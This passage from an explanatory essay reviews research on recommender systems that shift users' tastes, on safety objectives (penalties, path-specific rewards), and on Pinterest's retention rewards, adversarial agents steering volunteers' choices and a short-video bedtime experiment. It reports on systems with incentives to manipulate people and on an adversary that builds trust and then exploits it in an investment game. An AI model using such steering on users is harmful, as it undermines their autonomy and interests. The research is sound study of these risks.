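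They then need a standard for judging the forecast. Because they cannot list every good or bad change in taste, they name some changes they consider fairly safe and penalise recommenders that lead people elsewhere. One safe reference is the person's original tastes. Another is the tastes the person would develop with a feed that chose at random, which stands in for how tastes change "naturally". The training objective values each chosen item by three sets of tastes:

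score = value by present tastes + ν₁ × value by original tastes + ν₂ × value by random-feed tastes

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and the experiments weighted all three terms equally. With Ana's click probabilities, and assuming that a random feed would not change her tastes, chess scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 today and 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.5 tomorrow, for a total of 2.7. Cooking scores 1.5 each day, for a total of 3.0, so the system no longer gains by changing her taste.

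Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated people, because nobody can observe real people's tastes directly. They designed the simulation so that people with some tastes chose more predictably than others, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. Each figure below is the average total over a simulated person's whole history.

| Recommender | By present tastes | By original tastes | By random-feed tastes | Sum |
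|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system earned the most engagement by drawing almost everyone towards the same tastes. Judged by people's original tastes, the items they chose had slightly negative value. The myopic system pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely stopped the long-horizon system from shifting tastes, but it also reduced that system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that competes for attention may disagree.

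Those results came from systems that trained on the simulated people themselves. In a harder test, the systems trained only on the network's imitation of people, as a company's system would have to. The penalised system still did well, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. An engineer who used such a network to decide whether a single system was safe enough to launch could be badly misled.

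### Rewarding only some of the effects

Another approach is to stop counting any reward that a system earns by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls something "delicate" if designers cannot easily specify how it should be and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A path-specific objective gives the system credit for the effects of a recommendation, except those that come from changing something delicate, such as users' tastes.

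To calculate it, designers estimate how tastes would have developed under some default, such as random recommendations, and use those tastes to work out future rewards. If Ana's default tastes are her present ones, showing chess today earns 0.4 and tomorrow's video adds at most 0.5, because the calculation doesn't include her new interest in chess. Cooking earns 1.0 over the two days, so the system chooses cooking. If Ana comes to like chess for any reason, the system can then recommend it.

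Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path for a reward of 1, but it will use the short one if the person has already fallen in.

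They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' news site. Over 100 runs, it slowed the change in the simulated readers' interests with little loss of accuracy. Their interests still changed, because the readers grew fonder of whatever they saw and an accurate recommender shows each reader the same topics repeatedly. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the side effects of ordinary recommendation are harmless.

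The method also needs an estimate of the tastes a person would have had under the default, which nobody will observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally cannot provide this estimate over more than one step. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions, and errors in either would carry over into the objective.

### Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable

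Ana might be glad that a feed introduced her to chess. In the worked examples, both the penalty and the path-specific objective prevent the introduction, because they don't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

Ashton and Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) that causal analysis cannot distinguish manipulation from changes in preference that people want. A designer also has to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell people how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask for consent, but they concede that the system might then learn to change the meta-preferences.

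Carroll and colleagues use two safe references, a user's original tastes and a random feed, and neither avoids the problem. Original tastes become outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently, and a system tied to the old profile would serve that user badly. A random feed is hardly natural, since it would show Ana many things she would never have looked for. Carroll and colleagues intend their safe region as a cautious starting point and accept that it will rule out some harmless recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues leave designers to decide which parts of a person count as delicate. In their simulation they protect readers' interests but let the system build loyalty, because they think a good service may fairly earn it, though a critic of habit-forming apps might count loyalty as delicate too.

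### What Pinterest trains its system to do

Some companies now train their feeds on what happens after the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, where people browse images called Pins and save them to collections. Its stated aim is retention, meaning that people keep coming back. Return visits are rare, arrive late and are hard to trace to a particular recommendation, so the engineers do not train on them directly. Instead, they looked for behaviour within a visit that tends to come before more frequent use.

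The researchers started with people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and recorded these people's activity on a given day. About 4% went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers used a statistical model to search roughly a thousand measures of the day's activity for signs of that change. Given one person who increased their use this much and one who did not, the model would correctly identify which was which 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

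Saving Pins, following a trail of related Pins and engaging closely with several subjects all predicted more frequent use. Skimming many subjects predicted less frequent use, once Wang and colleagues allowed for how much each person had seen. They also found that people who opened and saved a Pin from the home feed went on to view more pages. The typical gap before the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after visits of more than five minutes than after shorter ones.

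Wang and colleagues call this evidence "observational rather than causal". Someone who has just started planning a wedding will probably save many Pins and come back often, whatever the feed shows. Encouraging other people to save more Pins might not bring them back.

From this analysis they built three rewards. The main one is for deeper sessions. For each Pin that the system might recommend, it predicts the trail of actions that would follow if the person opened it, and adds up the valuable ones, such as saves, downloads and screenshots:

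reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the first action after the recommendation, r₂ the value of the second, and so on until the visit ends. If γ were 0.9 and a save were worth 1, a save at the third step would add 0.81. A second reward is negative and applies when someone opens a Pin, leaves it almost immediately and does nothing useful afterwards. The third encourages new interests. In training, the engineers doubled the weight of examples in which a person engaged with a Pin unlike their established interests.

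The ranking score combines predicted immediate responses with predicted later rewards. The engineers adjust the weights separately, trying to improve retention without reducing immediate engagement.

Each reward was tested on the home feed in a randomised experiment with 1.5% of traffic, usually for three to four weeks. A successful session is a visit with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search.

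| Reward | Successful sessions | Time spent | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Penalty for abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| New interests | +0.1% | +0.15% | Share of weekly users with two or more interests +0.18% |

The gain for deeper sessions was fewer than four extra successful sessions per thousand. But the ranking caused these effects, unlike the patterns in the retention analysis. An early version of the penalty treated every Pin closed within one second as abandoned. Early results showed an improvement in the home feed's overall figures, but over a longer period, less frequent users engaged less and returned less often. The decline went away after the engineers cut the limit to half a second for those users.

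This system has a longer horizon than one trained on the next click, but its main reward stops at the end of the visit, far short of the months over which Ana might come to love cooking. A change in taste that increased engagement weeks later could influence the system only through the engineers' choice of rewards and weights. They base that choice partly on retention, much as the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments favoured programs with good later scores. The reward for new interests comes closest to an incentive to change people. Engineers chose it deliberately, and it favours broader interests rather than the narrow, predictable ones the simulations produced.

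### Reinforcement learning on other platforms

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube's homepage of a method that estimates the long-term value of each video in a set of recommendations. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that live tests of another reinforcement learning method at YouTube changed watch time by less than 1%. Engineers ran these tests against a site that kept improving, so the gains cannot be added together.

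*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports larger figures. Pinterest engineers trained a system to maximise engagement over a whole visit and tested it on a video platform. The number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%. Visits also became 4.71% deeper, though only among those with at least ten interactions, and the new system may have changed which visits reached that length.

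The system was trained in a simulator built from the platform's existing model, which predicts a person's next response from a profile and recent activity. The profile stayed fixed throughout each simulated visit, so the system could not learn to change someone's tastes over several months. It could still learn how one video affects the response to the next, as far as the existing model captured this effect.

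Reinforcement learning doesn't always involve a long horizon. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments at the Chinese video company Kuaishou in which the reward was the view-through rate, a measure of whether people watch what the system recommends. The engineers judged the results by watch time and time in the app.

### Other ways to earn a later click

A long-horizon system can earn more engagement by learning about people instead of changing them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the people with Ana's history click on chess videos with probability 0.8 on both days, and the other half never do. The average is 0.4, as before, and everyone clicks on cooking videos with probability 0.5. If the system shows everyone chess today, 40% click, which identifies them as chess fans. Tomorrow it shows them chess again and shows everyone else cooking. Tomorrow's expected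 clicks per person are 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the two-day total is 1.02, compared with 1.0 for showing cooking twice.

The system again gives up clicks now to get more later, but nobody's tastes have changed. A system can also bring people back by avoiding dull videos or varying what it shows.

A platform would learn to change tastes only if its recommendations could shift them enough to increase the reward within the period it covers. The effect would also have to be detectable in the data despite the other reasons people come and go, and changing people's tastes would have to increase the reward more than finding out what they already like. Most of these conditions were built into the simulations. Pinterest's engineers found the link between recommendations and return visits too weak and too slow to train on directly, and a gradual change in taste would probably be even harder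 to detect. Their tests counted visits, minutes and actions, not what people enjoy. An incentive and a capable learning algorithm are good reasons to look for such a change, but neither is evidence that a platform has learned to produce one.

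## Can software that predicts a person's choices steer them?

The simulated readers in the previous section changed because researchers had programmed them to. Real people may be harder to steer. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained one system to predict people's choices and a second to exploit those predictions, then tested the second on volunteers (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*).

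### Practising on an imitation of people

The researchers first record people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. A small neural network then learns to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results of those choices. It summarises the person's history in a few numbers, which it updates after every choice. Dezfouli and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* lists networks with three to ten of these numbers, depending on the task.

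The researchers then freeze the network and use it as a stand-in for a person. They train a reinforcement learning system, which they call the adversary, against the stand-in many thousands of times, which would take far too long with real people. The adversary controls what happens after each choice and receives a reward when the stand-in behaves as the researchers want. Pinterest's engineers trained RecoMind in a similar way.

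Finally, the adversary interacts with new people. In two of the three tasks, the network updates its summary after each real choice the person makes, and the adversary uses that summary to select its next action.

### Three tasks

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to find the best way of influencing a simple choice, and Dezfouli and colleagues borrowed its task. A person chooses between two squares 100 times. Each choice brings either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares, if any, hold a reward. Its goal is to make people prefer one square, the target, but it must put exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the session.

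Simulations showed how the adversary got around this limit. It placed rewards behind the target when the person was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when the person was unlikely to look there. It often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the person had settled on that square, it rewarded them only occasionally, which was enough to keep them there, and used up the other square's rewards while they weren't choosing it. If the person switched to the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while.

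The person underestimates the other square because they rarely choose it when it has a reward, just as Ana's feed underestimated chess.

The second task tests self-control. People see 350 signals and must press a key for the common kind, which makes up 90% of them, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the signals and had no information about each person's responses. It put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert to them.

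The third is an investment game with ten rounds. In each round a person receives 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and chooses how many to invest. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to the adversary, which returns none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and kept everything in the last round. They trained another to equalise the two players' total earnings, and people invested more with it as the game went on.

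| Task | People whose choices trained the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Key pressing | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment, highest earnings | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than random repayments did |
| Investment, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments |

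All four results were statistically significant, but they differ in strength. The first is large, since people chose one square more than twice as often as another that held as many rewards. The second amounts to about two extra mistakes in 350 signals, among people attentive enough to make fewer than 32 errors. In the investment game, random repayment is a weak baseline, because a person trying to make money would probably also do better than chance.

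### Is a model of the person necessary?

The adversary depended on an accurate model of the learner, and a strategy that exploits one kind of learner may barely work on another. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version against Q-learning, the simple learning algorithm from the previous section. It led Q-learners to the target 73% of the time, but led the network that imitated people there only 58% of the time. The version trained against that network reached 76% against it and 55% against Q-learners.

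A much simpler method can also steer people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) won Dan and Loewenstein's competition with a rule they wrote by hand, which they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They guessed that people like regular patterns. Their program rewarded every second choice of the target square, then every third, then every fourth, so that people could spot each new pattern and confirm it. If someone tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back. The program used up most of the other square's rewards while people were following the pattern, and left the rest until the end.

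The 262 people who faced this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved. The two experiments used separate groups of people, so the comparison is indirect, but the task, the pay and the source of volunteers were the same. In this task, a predictive model was enough to steer people, but a program built on one good idea about human psychology worked about as well. The advantage of the trained system is that nobody has to supply such an idea, so engineers could apply the same procedure to a task whose weak points they don't understand.

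Following the pattern cost people very little. They collected about 25 rewards on average, the same as someone choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28, while everyone else averaged 24.6. The difference was worth only about three cents, so people had hardly any reason to check the other square more often. Someone choosing a mortgage might compare the options more carefully, but neither experiment tested this.

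The volunteers also had no earlier preference between the squares, no friends recommending one of them and nothing else to do on the screen. Outside the laboratory, such competing influences may overwhelm a subtle one. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, which found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect in their own task was 1.16 standard deviations. They regard that as a lower bound, because they chose many details of their program arbitrarily and could improve it. This may be true of the two-square task, but we can't infer from it how much of the effect would remain on a live platform. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked.

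Neither experiment showed a lasting change. People's choices shifted during a session in which the software controlled every reward. To test whether people's preferences had changed, the researchers would have had to bring them back later and let them choose between the same squares with the rewards placed at random.

### A geometric explanation and a proposed audit

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the two-square and key-pressing tasks using a network small enough to map, which summarises a person's history in four numbers. If researchers repeatedly feed it the same event, such as choosing one square and getting nothing, its prediction can settle at a value called a fixed point. If nearby values move towards it, the fixed point is called an attractor.

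For unrewarded choices, the fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under the adversary. If these values are log-odds, where 0 means an even chance, the predicted chance of choosing a given square rose from 44% to 75%. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the pattern to which people's choices return, rather than manipulating one choice at a time, so that people no longer switch squares after an unrewarded choice.

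The fixed points can make the effect look larger than it was. A fixed point is where the network would end up if the same signal kept coming, but in the key-pressing task the signal to hold back made up only a tenth of the total. The fixed point for that signal moved from −2.81 to +1.32. Read as log-odds of pressing the key, that is a rise in probability from 6% to 79%, yet people made only about two extra errors.

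George and colleagues also report that they could predict who was susceptible. Susceptibility had a correlation of −0.60 with a person's fixed point under ordinary conditions, and the 36% of people who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. The slope was −0.86, so people who started one unit lower were on average 0.86 units more susceptible. If susceptibility here means the distance a person's fixed point moved, a slope of −1 would arise if people finished at the same value on average, wherever they began. The result may therefore show that people ended up in similar places, rather than that some people have a trait that makes them easy to steer.

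They propose using the method to audit companies. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point drifted outside the normal range. To know the normal range, the auditor would need records of similar people whom nobody was steering, which may not exist on a platform that has always ranked its content. A user's fixed point could also drift because of a new job or friend. A sad face is plainly not a reward, but an auditor would have to decide which videos in a feed count as unrewarding.

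### When people can see the prediction

The volunteers in those experiments never saw the software's predictions, but many shops and video sites display theirs, for example as the number of stars they expect a customer to give.

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) report three laboratory experiments on whether a recommender's predicted ratings influence the ratings people give. In the first two, people saw a predicted rating, watched a television programme and then immediately rated it. Their ratings rose or fell with the prediction, and when the researchers moved predictions away from the system's real estimates, ratings moved in proportion. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not simply repeating the last number they had seen.

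Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana would give a programme 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and that seeing one moves her rating a third of the way towards it. The site predicts 4.5 stars and she gives 3.5. The prediction looks more accurate than it was because it changed her rating: the log shows an error of 1 star, but the site overestimated her enjoyment by 1.5.

The error can shrink over time. If the site next predicts 3.5 for a similar programme, she rates it about 3.2, and the predictions approach her true rating of 3. In the earlier click example, the forecast stayed too high because a better position on the page always brought extra clicks, but a displayed rating no longer changes the rating a person gives once it matches their own opinion.

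A higher rating does not necessarily mean that Ana enjoyed the programme more. She may have been unsure how to turn her enjoyment into a number and used the prediction as a guide. A later experiment by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, partly supports this explanation. Showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced its effect on people's ratings, but no display removed the bias completely. The bias arose partly because the prediction used the same kind of scale as the person's answer.

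Forecasts can also change actions. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making*, Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen (2017) had 40 people play 180 rounds of a game in which inflating a balloon earns money but risks bursting it. Telling players that the odds might soon improve or worsen changed how far they inflated the balloon and how much they earned. These effects persisted during the game even though the odds never systematically changed.

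### Songs that only looked popular

People may read a download count as a prediction that they will like what others liked, although it is not one. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. Only some could see what earlier visitors had chosen. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and failures and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed, though the best songs still rarely did badly.

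In an experiment with 12,207 people, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) then reversed the popularity shown to visitors, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, as the rumour about Merton's bank did. But the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but some choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option look more popular, so more people choose it.

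Suppose a better song has only 10% of the downloads and its one rival has the rest. One visitor in five picks the better song regardless of its popularity, and the others copy the previous group of visitors in proportion to its choices. The better song's share rises to 28% in the next group, then 42%, then 54%, and keeps rising. If the other four in five instead always pick whichever song is ahead, the better song's share rises to 20% and stays there. Whether the better song recovers therefore depends on how people follow the crowd as well as on how many do.

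Correcting a wrong prediction also depends on people being able to find the better song. Visitors to the music site could listen to any song. But if a feed places an item too low for anyone to see, no independent viewers can show that the prediction was wrong.

### Learning a bias from an AI that learned it from people

In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, software learned a small error from one group of people and passed a larger one to another group. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

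The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them were "more sad", a program would be right most often by answering "more sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this slight imbalance, it always answered "more sad". When they used correct labels and switched 3% of them, the network's bias stayed at three percentage points. A feed can exaggerate in a similar way if it always shows Ana cooking content because she is slightly more likely to click on it than on chess.

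Another 50 people judged the faces alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time. A separate group did so only 11% of the time when another person disagreed.

More importantly, the share of "more sad" responses among people's first answers rose from 51% in the first of six blocks of trials to 61% in the last. People gave each of these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set. People who saw other people's answers showed no significant increase.

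Part of the difference came from what people believed about the source of the answers. The share in the last block was 55% both when Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as a person's and when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

An accurate system had the opposite effect in a second experiment, in which people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's estimates by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally by Glickman and Sharot's measures. Asking users whether a system has affected them may therefore miss some of its influence.

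In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. After looking at these images, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager among six people 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure went from 28% to 27%. These experiments changed people's judgements rather than their tastes, using images and one-word answers without the arguments that a chatbot can add.

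Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not run it a second time. To do that, they would have had to train a new network on the second group's answers and test it on a third group. The new network might exaggerate the bias further, or people might start to notice that its answers were wrong.

The experiment also ended too early to show how long the learned bias lasts. People who judged the faces alone began with a small bias towards "more sad" that shrank within a few dozen trials, without anyone correcting them. A bias learned from the network may fade in the same way once people stop seeing its answers.

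## Has the whole loop been observed on a live platform?

Glickman and Sharot did not retrain their network on the people it had influenced. Live platforms constantly retrain on the people they influence, and Luo and colleagues tracked the results for nine weeks in their study of a bedtime campaign.

The campaign ran in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours in the app. Each video fills the screen and plays automatically, so people at least glance at everything the system recommends.

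### One boosted clip

Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded the bedtime clips, speaking as if to a friend. Each clip was under 30 seconds long. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended once a clip had appeared in the person's feed. Everyone else had the ordinary ranking, which also showed the clips occasionally.

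Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the comparison group.

| Campaign week | Effect of being assigned to the treatment group | Estimated effect of having a clip in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time in the app from 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Time watching videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
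| Time watching live streams | Not significant | Not significant |

The effect on late-night use shrank to 6.9% in the following week and 3.6% in week eight. Total time in the app stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the groups no longer differed significantly.

The late-night effect in the campaign week is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was 15 times its standard error when Luo and colleagues counted each user once. The groups had used the app almost equally in the week before the campaign. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no effect, as expected, because the bonus could not reach them.

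The message may still have reduced late-night use for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though the difference was marginally significant.

### How a reminder could retrain the feed

Luo and colleagues explain the rise by forced exploration, where exploration means showing people items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn from their responses. On this account, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and, as with Ana and chess, its low estimate kept those videos out of their feeds and so went uncorrected until the bonus put a celebrity there. The users' responses changed their profiles, and the system then recommended videos they liked better.

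In their mathematical model, changing a recommendation policy carries a penalty, so the system keeps its old policy unless its estimate of a person's taste moves past a threshold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana's ideal feed is 60% celebrity videos, the system's estimate is 20%, and the system changes her feed only if its estimate moves by more than 10 points. An ordinary week of viewing moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the truth, to 24%, so her feed stays the same. The campaign moves it halfway, to 40%, so her feed changes. In the model, the match between feed and taste is

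match = 1 − (ideal share − actual share)²

This rises from 0.84 to 0.96, and a better match leads Ana to watch more. Her taste has not changed at all.

The model includes only one round of ordinary learning. If the evidence added up from week to week, Ana's ordinary viewing would push the estimate past 30% within about a month. The error could last much longer only if her viewing revealed almost nothing about the neglected taste, or if the system discarded what it revealed.

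### What changed in people's feeds

Feeds also changed, as expected if profiles had changed. Luo and colleagues divided videos into 38 categories and found that games' share of recommendations in the treatment group rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%. The shares for anime and sports also rose, while those for books and current affairs fell. The categories that gained most tended to be those that, before the campaign, had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in the feeds of people who liked celebrities. The gain for games lasted throughout the following eight weeks.

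This is the best evidence for forced exploration, because it comes from what the system recommended as well as from what people watched. But the celebrity category's share rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% during the campaign, and more than half of that gain later disappeared. Even if the whole change came from people who saw a clip because of the bonus, they received less than one extra celebrity video in every 400. Across the treatment group, people watched about 0.17 more celebrity videos a day and 0.65 more gaming videos, which is odd if the system mainly learned that they liked celebrities.

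Causation could also run the other way. If feeds at 2 a.m. usually contain more games and fewer books, anyone who stays up later will see more games, even if their profile hasn't changed. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

Luo and colleagues also sorted people into fifths by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. The celebrity share of recommendations rose by 1.13% of its previous level in the second-highest fifth, by 1.71% in the middle fifth, by 0.62% in the two lowest, and not at all in the highest. They suggest that the system had the most to learn about people in the middle, but the differences between the fifths were not statistically significant. If the system had kept making wrong predictions because it withheld celebrity videos, one might also expect the largest change among the people who had received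 the fewest.

### Advertising or a later bedtime

The clips may have worked as advertisements. A friendly message from a famous actor could make people want more celebrity videos, or like the platform more.

To test this, Luo and colleagues calculated each category's conversion rate, the share of its recommended videos that people played. If the clips had advertised celebrity content, people should have become especially likely to play videos related to it. Instead, conversion rose in almost every category, including by 1.26% for games, 1.45% for pets and 0.44% for comedy. The increases were not significantly related to how close a category was to celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at choosing individual videos within each category.

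That makes advertising for celebrity content a less likely explanation, though with only 38 categories the test could have missed a modest relationship. Conversion would also rise broadly if people had become more willing to watch whatever came next. Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform, but they point out that time spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking did not control, didn't change. The estimate is precise enough to make a rise of much more than 1% unlikely. If people had simply grown fonder of the app, they would probably have watched more live streams too.

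A change of habit is harder to rule out. Someone who stays up scrolling for a few nights may start going to bed later and keep scrolling the feed without opening a live stream. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's existing viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of categories. This argument works for a habit of watching certain videos but is weaker for a habit of being awake at 2 a.m., which could change the mix by itself. A later bedtime would also give the system more data from those hours, so habit and retraining could strengthen each other.

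The weekly figures fall from 13.8% to 3.6% over eight weeks, which fits a fading habit. The decline could also fit forced exploration if ordinary viewing gradually corrected the same error in the comparison group, narrowing the gap between the groups. Other experiments have studied more directly whether habits outlast the recommendations that caused them.

### Can one clip raise late-night use by 93%?

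Assignment to the treatment group raised the share of people who had a reminder in their feed by 16.2 percentage points. If those extra people account for the whole 14.75% effect, it must have been about six times as large for them as for the whole group, or about 91% (14.75% divided by 0.162). The published estimate of 92.85% is slightly higher because it uses a slightly different baseline.

This calculation assumes that assignment changed people's behaviour only by putting a clip in their feed, which is reasonable because the bonus did nothing else. The result applies only to people who saw a clip because of the bonus, and others may have responded differently.

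The percentage is misleadingly high because its baseline is the average late-night use of everyone in the sample, including the roughly one third who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. The bonus could only reach people who opened the app during those hours. Compared with their average late-night use, the same increase is about 60%. If the clips mostly reached the heaviest night-time users, who load the feed most often, the true percentage would be lower still.

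Even so, the effect is surprisingly large. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day in the app, a 13.5% rise in total use is roughly a quarter of an hour more each day, all from one half-minute clip. The average user already received about eight celebrity videos a day and watched about three of them. Even the fifth of users who received the fewest had roughly three in a typical feed of 400, so it is hard to see how the system could learn so much from one more.

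A reminder may have revealed something more specific, such as a person's strong response to one actor at two in the morning. One response could also change the next few videos, and the person's responses to those would change the feed again. Luo and colleagues could not observe these steps inside the recommender, so they inferred from the feeds it produced that it had updated.

Results from comparable apps make the effect look even larger. The bedtime campaign raised time in the app by 2.18% when fewer than one person in five had a clip in their feed. *CREAD* (2024) puts the usual gain from a new production algorithm at only 0.1–0.2% of watch time on the short-video app Kwai. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a new method of ordering videos raised time in the Kuaishou app by 0.351% in a week-long test. Even the entirely new recommender in the *OneRec Technical Report* raised it by only 0.54% in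 Kuaishou's main app and 1.24% in a lighter version, although it handled only part of the traffic.

Deliberate exploration doesn't usually have such dramatic effects either. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary experiments often find that exploration has a neutral or even negative effect on engagement. They argue that these experiments miss benefits that take longer to appear.

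*PIE* (2023) describes an experiment that helps separate the effect of showing users unfamiliar content from the effect of learning from their responses. Two groups received unfamiliar content, but the recommender used what it learned from the responses in only one of them. Showing unfamiliar content strengthened connections between viewers and creators by 0.55% even without the learning. When the recommender both showed unfamiliar content and learned from the responses, the researchers found no significant effect on how much video people watched or whether they came back.

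To apply this design to the bedtime clips, researchers would show a clip to two groups and delete one group's responses before the system could train on them. If late-night use rose only in the group whose responses were kept, the retrained feed would be responsible. If it rose equally in both groups, the cause would have to be the clip's effect on people. A third group could see clips in which the same celebrities talked about something other than sleep.

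### When both groups share one recommender

The experiment compared people who used the same recommender at the same time. The recommender trains on everyone's responses, so the treatment group's responses could have changed the comparison group's feeds. For example, videos that became popular in one group may also have risen in the other group's rankings.

If these changes also led the comparison group to watch more, the measured gap would understate the campaign's effect, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the distortion to be small because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group, each received at most one boosted clip, and a user's profile depends mainly on their own history.

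The estimates are lower bounds only if what the model learned from the treatment group also made the comparison group watch more. If a model adjusted to late-night viewers suited other people slightly less well, the comparison group would have watched less, and the gap between the groups would overstate the effect. Because the treatment group had so few users, the error is probably small in either case.

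Luo and colleagues also note that the platform updates its models in batches, which limits how quickly data from one user can affect recommendations to others. But late-night use had already risen by 14.75% in the campaign week, when the bonus itself could add only one short clip. If forced exploration explains most of that rise, individual profiles must have changed within days, even if the shared models changed more slowly.

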